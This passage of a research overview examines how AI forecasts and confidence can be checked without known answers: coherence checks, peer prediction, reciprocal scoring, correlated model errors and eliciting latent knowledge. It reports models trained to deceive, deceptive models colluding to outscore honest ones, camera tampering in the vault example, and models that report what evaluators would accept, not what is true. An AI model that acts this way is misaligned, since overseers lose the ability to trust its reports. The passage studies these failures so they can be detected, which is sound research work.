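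| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.40 |

The first two columns of numbers use different kinds of average, so each can be compared across models but not with the other column. GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had a persistent gap that noise could not explain, though GPT-6.1 Sol's was very small. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but most of GLM's seems to come from wording, so averaging several replies would probably reduce it, while Gemini's would remain. These estimates come from only 83 cases and have wide intervals.

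The last column matters most for unchecked questions. For every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the average error of answers with a gap of 0.1 or less.

The link between inconsistency and error is partly arithmetic. If a model's direct answer is 60% but its answers to the parts of the question imply 40%, at least one of those figures is 10 or more points from the correct probability, whatever that is. Agreement between the two figures doesn't show that either is correct, because both could be wrong by the same amount.

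A large gap also doesn't show which answer to keep. When Gemini's two answers differed by more than 0.5, the one built from its parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku. Potash could calculate these rates only because the items had known answers.

All seven models did well on simpler checks. The probabilities they gave to a set of alternatives typically summed to within 2 percentage points of 100%. A test that used only negation would have missed most of the failures.

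### Errors that pass every check

A model that gives 95% to a false claim and 5% to its negation is coherent, so no set of bets against it guarantees a profit. Yet its total squared error is 0.95² + 0.95² = 1.805, out of a possible 2. A model that gives 60% to both the claim and its negation fails the check, although its total squared error is only 0.52. Arbitrage detects the part of the error that comes from disagreement between replies, and this part can be tiny. When the two replies add up to 6 points more or less than 100%, correcting them guarantees a reduction in total squared error of less than 0.002.

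Consistency checks can miss a false belief when a model's other answers follow from it. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the wooden panel of a disputed van Eyck comes from a tree felled in 1460, nineteen years after the painter's death. It assigns a 2% chance that van Eyck painted the picture, a 98% chance that somebody else did, and a 1% chance that van Eyck painted it in Bruges. It also estimates that the chance he painted it would be 60% if the tree had been felled before 1441. These estimates can all fit a single probability distribution. An evaluator could ask a thousand more questions and find no contradiction, because the model reasons correctly from the false date. Asking other models may not help if they learned the same date.

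A model can also look more coherent just because it has become more confident. Li, He and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Calibration* that a model whose answers are all close to 0% or 100% has little room to miss on the negation check. For example, a model that gives 99% to a statement and 2% to its negation misses by one point. If a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, it may look more coherent while its forecasts get worse. *Beyond Calibration* therefore repeats its comparison of a commercial model, Jev, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B on pairs where the two models gave similar probabilities. Jev was still more coherent, so confidence didn't explain the difference.

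A model can also fail a check without being inconsistent. Two questions that look like exact opposites may differ in a deadline or a definition, and then their probabilities need not sum to 100%. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand for this reason, but still thought they might have missed some differences in meaning.

### Training for coherence

Consistency checks don't require known answers, so a developer could use them to train a model on questions whose answers nobody can check. Andrews proposes penalising a model during training by the size of the best Dutch book. The nonprofit LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI, whose training also penalises inconsistent probabilities. Other researchers apply a consistency penalty to a model's internal activations instead of its stated probabilities.

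Forcing a model to be coherent is useful because users then get the same answer however they phrase or divide a question. This matters when a larger system combines many of the model's probabilities. But so far there is little evidence that forcing coherence makes a model more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues tried a version of it without training. They asked GPT-4o mini a question along with related ones, found the coherent forecasts that would guarantee the largest gain over its replies, and kept the corrected answer to the original question. The model became more coherent on the check they had used, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The guaranteed gain applies to the whole set of forecasts and they kept only one, which makes this result less surprising.

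Fluri and colleagues saw something similar when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large failures on the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Training on real outcomes may work better. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced a model's arbitrage violations, although nobody had trained it to be consistent. That fits the idea that models become more coherent partly by learning more about the world. Making a model coherent directly needn't teach it anything about the world, since it can pass every negation check by answering one question and subtracting that answer from 100% to get the other.

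Training a model on consistency checks makes passing them weaker evidence that it is accurate. Suppose that 80% of accurate models and 30% of inaccurate ones pass a set of checks. If a model had a 50% chance of being accurate beforehand, passing raises that chance to 73%. After training, 99% of accurate models and 95% of inaccurate ones might pass, so passing would raise the chance from 50% to only 51%. A developer could keep some checks out of training, but these will help only if what a model learned from the other checks isn't enough to pass them.

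Better reasoning could have a similar effect even if nobody trains models on the checks. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it was given all 14 questions at once, presumably because it could then make the numbers add up. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that language models generally broke Bayes' rule when revising their beliefs, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. As models get better at this arithmetic, they will fail fewer checks, and passing will be weaker evidence that their starting assumptions are true.

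Many models still fail consistency checks when they see the questions separately. Adding an irrelevant remark such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. Evaluators can therefore make the test more demanding by asking each question in a new session and varying the irrelevant details.

### A forecaster's view of its own calibration

One could also ask the model directly whether its probabilities are calibrated. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, as weather forecasters do, must give a probability of 1 to being calibrated in the long run. This applies to the whole record and to any infinite series of days within it, provided that whoever picks each day does so before seeing its outcome.

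The proof uses only the forecaster's own probabilities. Take each day's outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) and subtract the forecast. The forecaster must expect this difference to be zero on average, whatever has happened before, since otherwise the forecast would have been different. The running total is then like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, with a variance of at most 1/4 a day. After n days, the average difference has a standard deviation of at most

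1 / (2√n)

After 10,000 days, the standard deviation of the average error is half a percentage point. An average error of five points over that time would be ten standard deviations, so a coherent forecaster must start out practically certain that it will not happen.

None of this depends on whether the forecaster knows anything about weather. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. That person is coherent and so, by the theorem, is certain of being calibrated. Good and bad forecasters who are coherent share this certainty, so it is no evidence of how good a forecaster is.

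Dawid found his own result troubling because forecasters are often badly calibrated in practice, and it seems unreasonable to give something so common a probability of zero. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that a coherent forecaster can learn about the weather from poor results, but can never change how it learns because of them. A forecaster that adjusts its probabilities because its record is bad is no longer coherent. Kadane was less worried. He argued that a complete set of probabilities already includes a response to every possible run of outcomes, even a long run of misses, though no human could write one down.

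Oakes (1985) showed that no coherent forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. As in Foster and Vohra's game, an opponent who can predict the forecasts can choose the weather to defeat them. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, proved that the sequences on which a given forecaster fails are typical in a topological sense. This shows that a forecaster's certainty that it will be calibrated comes from its own assumptions about which sequences are likely. It doesn't show that forecasters usually fail, because "typical" here doesn't mean probable and real weather isn't chosen to defeat forecasts.

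Dawid thought the problem was harmless for a statistical system that people build and supervise, because they can replace the system when its forecasts conflict with events. An AI model's supervisors can do this only for questions they check, because they never see the conflict on the others.

The theorem also stops applying when the forecaster gets no feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that, without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of events it regards as interchangeable only if it also regards them as independent. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about medieval trade with 80% confidence, and every answer relies on the same archive. The model gives equal probability to the archive being sound, in which case 95% of its answers are right, and corrupt, in which case 65% are. Its confidence in each answer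 is coherent, since 80% is the average of the two. But by the model's own probabilities, the number of correct answers should be about 95 or about 65, and 80 is unlikely. A coherent model can expect to be calibrated on these questions only by assuming that no shared error, such as a corrupt archive, affects its answers.

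## Can AI systems be scored against one another instead of against the truth?

A model's answers can be consistent with one another and still rest on one corrupt archive. A second model that learned from other sources might disagree, and an evaluator can see the disagreement without knowing which model is right. Peer prediction also works without the ground truth, scoring each report by how well it predicts other participants' reports. The idea is that when two informed parties see related evidence, an honest report from one helps predict the other's.

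### Paying for information instead of agreement

Suppose a journal sends a long proof to several referees, who work independently. Half of such proofs contain an error. Each referee reports an error in 40% of flawed proofs and 10% of sound ones, so 25% of all reports mention an error.

A referee who thinks she has found an error should be 80% sure that the proof is flawed. But she should expect only 34% of her colleagues to report an error, because most of them would miss it. If the journal pays referees for agreeing with one another, she can expect to earn more by calling the proof sound.

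A peer prediction score pays her for the information in her report:

score = ln P(colleague's report, given hers) − ln P(colleague's report)

If she reports an error, the predicted chance that a colleague does too rises from 25% to 34%. If she calls the proof sound, it falls to 22%. Given what she has seen, her expected score for reporting the error is

0.34 × ln(0.34 / 0.25) + 0.66 × ln(0.66 / 0.75) = 0.020

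and her expected score for calling the proof sound is −0.018. Honesty pays, even though most of her colleagues will probably disagree with her.

### The Bayesian truth serum

To calculate that score, the journal has to know how often referees find errors. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score for answer k as

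score = ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of respondents who gave answer k, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p_j is the respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first term is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions and has a maximum of zero.

Suppose 100 referees read a flawed proof. Forty report an error and predict that 34% will do so. The other 60 call the proof sound and predict that 22% will report an error.

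| Report | Actual share | Predicted share | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 40% | 26.2% | 0.424 | −0.008 | 0.42 |
| Sound | 60% | 73.0% | −0.196 | −0.082 | −0.28 |

The minority scores higher, and its answer is correct. The scoring works because a person's own opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. Referees who found an error expect more colleagues to find one than the other referees do, so they should expect "error" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average prediction. If the proof were sound, only about ten referees would report an error, fewer than anyone predicted, and those ten would score lower. A related method, the "surprisingly popular" algorithm, picks the answer that is more common than predicted, and it would be right in both cases.

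If everyone else is honest, honesty is each respondent's best strategy, which makes it an equilibrium. The proof assumes many respondents who share the same prior beliefs and whose evidence is independent once the underlying distribution of answers is fixed.

The score rewards people for reporting what they believe, which may be false. Mytsyk and colleagues used it to train a small language model to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to adopt a user's stated opinion. They treated 64 of the model's answers to the same question as if they came from 64 people. The share of answers that changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training used no correct answers. The training could recover correct answers because the model could often give them when nobody pressed it. The method does not help in this way with a false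 belief that the model reports with or without pressure.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, applied a simpler version to forecasting, paying forecasters for predicting what other forecasters would say. To test whether this reduces accuracy, they began with questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new Covid cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five $100 prizes, and compared them with 17 superforecasters.

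| Group | Who won the prizes | Error of central forecasts | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | Those closest to the actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Those closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | Five people drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | Those closest to the actual outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are medians on a scale based on the control group, and lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as outcome scoring on central forecasts (p = 0.40) and slightly worse across the whole range (p = 0.03). Both clearly beat the control group. Participants spent about as long on the survey under both methods, so expecting to be scored against experts seems to motivate people about as well as expecting to be scored against events.

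The second study used counterfactual questions. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect Covid deaths, and each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's median. The teams worked separately, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to the teams' favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

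The forecasters also estimated total deaths, which could be checked. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and deaths had exceeded that by nearly 207,000 before the end of September. The two teams' agreement on policies is therefore weak evidence that their estimates of lives saved were the right size.

Reciprocal scoring might be used for questions about the next hundred years, such as how many people pandemics will kill in that time. The first study gives only limited support for this. Its participants tried to match superforecasters who were competing to predict the actual outcomes, which were known within four weeks. On a question about the next century, nobody in the tournament would have that incentive. The forecasters would also need to be good at predicting distant events, but their records cover short-range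 questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose the method for threats to humanity's survival, but argue it would be worthwhile even if the gains were modest and limited to the next one to five years.

### A weak expert and stronger models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers from language models. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's exact answer, first without the source's answer and then with it. The source's score is the increase in log probability, as in the referee example. The expert also sees the source's and target's answers to a few earlier questions, so it can learn how their answers are related. Every participant takes each role in turn.

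The expert doesn't have to know the right answer, so it can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share prior beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. Real models have different priors, so a second theorem allows for this. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are many participants and experts, their priors are independent draws from the same population, and those priors don't differ too much.

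In one experiment, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

The team also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from ones told to write convincing falsehoods. Direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the size gap exceeded a factor of 100, and it generally worked better as the gap widened. According to the team, a strong expert can often work out the target's answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms the weak expert's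 prediction more and loses more points.

Detecting a model that has been told to lie is easier than detecting an honest mistake. The team also measured how the scores correlated with whether answers were correct:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
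| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but it is a serious problem that the correlation turned negative with the largest expert, meaning that correct answers tended to get lower scores than incorrect ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few questions with known answers. That is sensible, but it assumes that an expert that works on those questions will also work on the unchecked ones.

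### Models that make the same mistakes

Peer prediction can reward a shared mistake as readily as shared knowledge, since either one makes two models' answers useful for predicting each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then both accept

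p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

of them. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 4% if their errors are independent, but 12% if the correlation is 0.5.

How often two models agree doesn't show how correlated their errors are. Suppose they judge a set of claims, half of them true, and agree on 84%. Each model might be right 91% of the time, with independent errors, in which case 99% of the claims they both accept are true. Or each might be right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, in which case only 86% are true. The verdicts look the same in both cases, so an evaluator without the answers can't tell whether to put 99% or 86% confidence in a claim that both models accept.

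Measured correlations are substantial. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten language-model judges that chose the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and by the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

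Faulty reference answers could account for some of that. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, three judges that were each right 96% of the time and erred independently would appear to be right 92% of the time, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the reference answers barely changed the correlation for their ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors of their own that a few more apparent errors would have little effect on it.

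Repeated samples from one model can share errors too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) asked two models 99 trivia questions and then drew three more answers to each. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 did this on two of its eight errors. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for the confidence the models stated with their answers. These figures are rough because the models made so few errors.

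Majority votes can also be wrong because models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, though someone without the answers wouldn't know which model was best.

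The surprisingly popular algorithm is supposed to help when the majority is wrong. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tried it and four other ways of combining answers on five open models, and none consistently beat a single answer. The algorithm needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to miss it, and they rarely found such a minority among language models. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the algorithm's answer was right 80% of the time, partly because the exam's makers had selected questions that leading models failed.

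Agreement between models can be better evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Two models that make unrelated mistakes in a calculation will seldom get the same wrong number, whereas any two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question match. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on reasoning problems, choosing the majority answer from independently trained models can work better than using a model trained to grade each step. In its analysis, this advantage depends on the models' errors not being strongly correlated.

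Using models from different developers seems to reduce shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models, reading each one's verdict from its internal activations. With one method of reading them, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another method it was slightly higher for different-family pairs. Hossain and colleagues made errors more independent by combining strong models with weak ones, but this didn't always make the vote more accurate. On one dataset, a vote among three models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group. On a second dataset, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against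 68.0%.

An evaluator can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers by extending consistency checks to two models. If both accept that 40 is less than 90 and also accept that 40 is more than 90, they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could establish that at least 11% were. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those responses are as consistent as correct ones.

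### Collusion and empty agreement

Even models with independent knowledge might not report it, because honesty is usually not the only equilibrium. All participants could give the same answer to every question. This would earn full marks under a rule that rewards agreement, but it scores zero under the Bayesian truth serum and the method of Qiu and colleagues, because a constant answer carries no information. But if every answer scores zero during training, the model has no reason to change. Mytsyk and colleagues had two training runs collapse this way, one after they removed the part of the score that rewards accurate predictions.

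Participants could also all report the opposite of what they believe. On yes-or-no questions, inverted answers carry exactly as much information as honest ones, so the truth serum gives both the same score. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that gradual training is unlikely to shift a model from honesty to inversion, because a trained model starts out close to honest and any mixture of honest and inverted answers scores worse than either alone. They didn't try scoring each participant across several questions, which could remove the problem.

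Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters who do little or no work. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they give the same number for pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search, and nobody would gain by departing from the others. The proposed solution is to include at least one forecaster whom everybody knows to be diligent, so that the others have to work to match her. This assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same number, which is doubtful for a forecast covering a hundred years. Forecasters could also cheat by contacting a friend on the other team, though the organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous and adding more of them.

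Collusion may be harder to prevent among AI systems, since many participants can be copies of one model. The theorems of Qiu and colleagues cover a participant that deceives alone, not a group that colludes. When they made two or three of four participants deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive models higher scores than the honest ones. A much weaker expert was more resistant to deception, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

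The theorems also consider only false answers that depend on the model's honest answer. Models could instead all base their answers on the same irrelevant feature of the question. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no correct answer, but different models' choices still had correlations as high as 0.35. A peer prediction score would reward that agreement too, unless the expert could predict it from the question alone.

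## Does stated confidence reflect what the model knows or what people would believe?

Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them further on human judgments of their answers. People's mistakes can therefore affect a model's confidence even when the model has enough information to avoid them. When a model gives a proof 90% confidence, that number might be its estimate of the probability that the proof is sound, or of the probability that a referee will accept it. These probabilities are the same if referees always judge such proofs correctly, but they can differ widely if the proof contains an error that most referees miss.

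### Two possible reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and picks plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so in that sense it knows the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts.

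The developers could add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the system's own calculations, and train it on simple cases where people can tell from the video what happened. This training could produce an honest reporter, which translates the system's own picture of events into human terms. It could also produce an evaluation simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Both would answer every training case correctly, so the training data cannot favour the honest one. If the people who label the cases make a mistake, the data favour the simulator, because it copies the mistake.

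### When the label is a verdict

Asking for probabilities and using a proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. If developers score a stated probability against an evaluator's verdict, the expected Brier score is best when the model states the chance that the evaluator accepts the claim. This chance is

P(accept) = P(true) × P(accept if true) + P(false) × P(accept if false)

Suppose a model estimates that a proof has a 20% chance of being sound, and that referees would accept it 98% of the time if it is sound and 88% of the time if it is flawed. The chance of acceptance is then 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.88, or 90%, and the scoring rule rewards the model for reporting 90%.

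The table below compares the two reporters on three invented claims, assuming the model's own probabilities are accurate. Each pair of scores gives the honest reporter's expected Brier score first and the simulator's second (lower is better).

| Claim | Honest report | Simulator's report | Scored against verdicts | Scored against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claim that evaluators always judge correctly | 90% | 90% | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.09 |
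| Convincing proof that is probably flawed | 20% | 90% | 0.58, 0.09 | 0.16, 0.65 |
| Odd-looking result that is probably right | 95% | 30% | 0.63, 0.21 | 0.05, 0.47 |

If every scored claim is like the first one, the scores do not distinguish between the reporters. If developers also use human verdicts to score claims like the other two, training pushes the model towards simulating what people would believe.

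Random errors by evaluators do less harm than errors that depend on how convincing a claim looks. If evaluators reverse the right verdict on a random 10% of claims, the best report for a claim with a 95% chance of being true falls to 86%, and a 50% claim stays at 50%. The order of the claims doesn't change, and anyone who knows the 10% rate can convert the numbers back. Errors that depend on how convincing a claim looks can reverse the order, as they do for the last two claims in the table. To correct that, someone would need to know which convincing claims are false.

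Developers sometimes train a model's answers and its confidence together, and then the model can also choose which answer to give. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that some rewards for calibration encourage deliberately wrong answers. Under the Brier score alone, an honestly reported answer with a chance p of being correct costs p(1 − p) on average. That is 0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance, but zero for an answer that is certainly wrong and comes with 0% confidence. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive, because the expected total is then

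p − p(1 − p) = p²

which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. But if "correct" means that an evaluator accepted the answer, p is the chance of acceptance. The same formula then rewards the model for choosing the most convincing answer and stating accurately how convincing it is.

### The impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument about the two reporters into theorems. They represent training as a causal diagram in which facts affect what the model and the evaluator observe, and the reward depends on the model's answer and the evaluator's verdict. They count an answer as honest if it is the one the model considers most probable, given what it has observed. An honest answer can therefore be false, as when a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of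 their rare mistakes.

According to one theorem, every model that earns the highest possible expected reward is dishonest if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable. Mistakes are learnable when, on some training questions, the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Because the reward depends on matching the evaluator, the answer with the highest expected reward on those questions is the one the evaluator will probably accept, even though the model thinks another answer is more likely to be true.

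The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. During training, a model that gives true answers and a model that gives the answers the evaluator would approve behave identically and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only on later questions that the evaluator would get wrong. If training does not favour one of two models that perform equally well, it may produce the one that matches the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on a model's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback.

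### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem establishes only that training may produce a simulator, and it relies heavily on its premise. By definition, training is indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Once the simulator has a perfect training record, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem rules out a guarantee that training won't produce a simulator, but it does not estimate how likely that outcome is.

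*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, so training would tend to favor the simpler way of stating confidence. Reporting what the model knows might be simpler than simulating what a person would believe, because it can use what the model has already worked out, while simulation also requires working out what the person would conclude. This argument is weaker for language models, because they learned to predict human writing and so already contain detailed information about what people would say. It isn't obvious which would be simpler for them.

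The first theorem has a stronger conclusion but applies only to models that maximise their reward perfectly. Harris and colleagues point to experiments from 2023 in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of that model's mistakes but copied others. A model can be more honest if it doesn't fit its training labels perfectly, though this advantage may shrink as developers train models harder on the same kind of feedback.

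Friedl and colleagues also define honesty as giving the best guess. They set probabilities aside because chatbots mostly make plain assertions, but this definition is too lenient for confidence estimates. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that a proof is sound and a 90% chance that the evaluator will accept it. "Sound" is its best guess about both the truth and the verdict, so the evaluator has made no learnable mistake and the answer counts as honest. But a simulator would state 90% confidence, while an honest reporter would state 60%. With probabilities, the incentive to simulate appears whenever the two chances differ, even if both are above or both below 50%. The second theorem's argument needs little change to cover probabilities, because a perfect evaluator's verdict always has the same probability as the truth.

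### Changing the feedback

The theorems cover feedback on a model's behaviour, so they might not apply to feedback on its internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. For example, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from a model's activations) could flag answers that contradict what the model represents as true. But the probe would have to detect truth itself, and one trained on human labels could instead learn to detect what people accept as true.

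Evaluation-conditioned training keeps the flawed feedback but labels each training example with who will judge the answer and how reliable that judge is. In use, the model receives a label for a better judge than any described in training. The method is meant to teach the model how answers should change with the judge, so that it can extend the pattern to an ideal one.

Harris and colleagues tried this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had to tell users whether their answers to one-digit additions were correct. The model earned a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing with it, depending on how suggestible the judge was. The model saw a label giving the judge's suggestibility. The team then tested it with a label of 0%, which it had never seen.

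| Training | Wrong sums accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average for correct labels does not show how much the training runs differed. Six of the nine learned to follow the labels well, but the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

In a second experiment, the team trained another small model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the labels. The original model, before training on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

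These results show that describing the judge can change a model's answers, but they are weak evidence about questions nobody can check. The model could learn from the additions what a strict judge rewards, because some judges in training rewarded corrections more than agreement. Given a disputed proof and a label describing a perfect judge, the model might report the truth or what people imagine a perfect judge would conclude, and the training examples would fit either behavior.

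*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) uses game theory to model a human judge who compares answers from competing systems and tries to pick the better-informed one. The game has an equilibrium in which the informed system always tells the truth, and false answers come only from uninformed systems trying to win. This result requires a judge who actively chooses which system to reward. Developers usually train a reward model to imitate human choices and use it in place of the judge, so it is unclear whether the result would hold in ordinary training.

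### Popular wrong answers

Confidence can follow what people commonly write even without an evaluator. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six older models who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of languages in which it has a Wikipedia page, and also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question. They measured confidence internally, as the average probability the model gave to the words in its answer.

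Models tended to give higher confidence to wrong answers about films and songs when those answers appeared more often alongside the subject. With the other popularity measures held fixed, the rank correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. The correlation was no weaker in larger models. In one family, it was 0.20 for films at 7 billion parameters and 0.23 at 32 billion. Birthplaces showed little or no correlation (−0.10 to 0.04), probably because few articles mention both a player and the city.

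Ni and colleagues also report that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, but their figures are mixed. When GPT-3.5 Turbo got a birthplace wrong, the median city it named had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct city. When it got a director wrong, the median director it named had pages in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the correct director. The evidence is stronger for the link between popularity and confidence in films and songs.

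This doesn't show that the models were simulating anyone. A model that often read a producer's name beside a film's title may itself believe that the producer directed it. But the same text shapes what people believe, so the model's belief and the likely human judgment will often be wrong on the same questions.

When Ni and colleagues used the popularity measures to correct the models' confidence, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 76.5% to 25.4%, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. On these questions, correct answers usually had stronger written associations than wrong ones. But where the truth is obscure and the popular belief is false, the same correction would probably lower confidence in the right answer.

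### Training on approval

Training on human feedback rewards models more directly for sounding confident. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly attached high or low confidence scores to copies of the same answer and had reward models rate them. The reward models consistently gave higher ratings to the copies with higher confidence scores, whether or not the answer was good. Language models also stated higher confidence after training on human feedback than before it.

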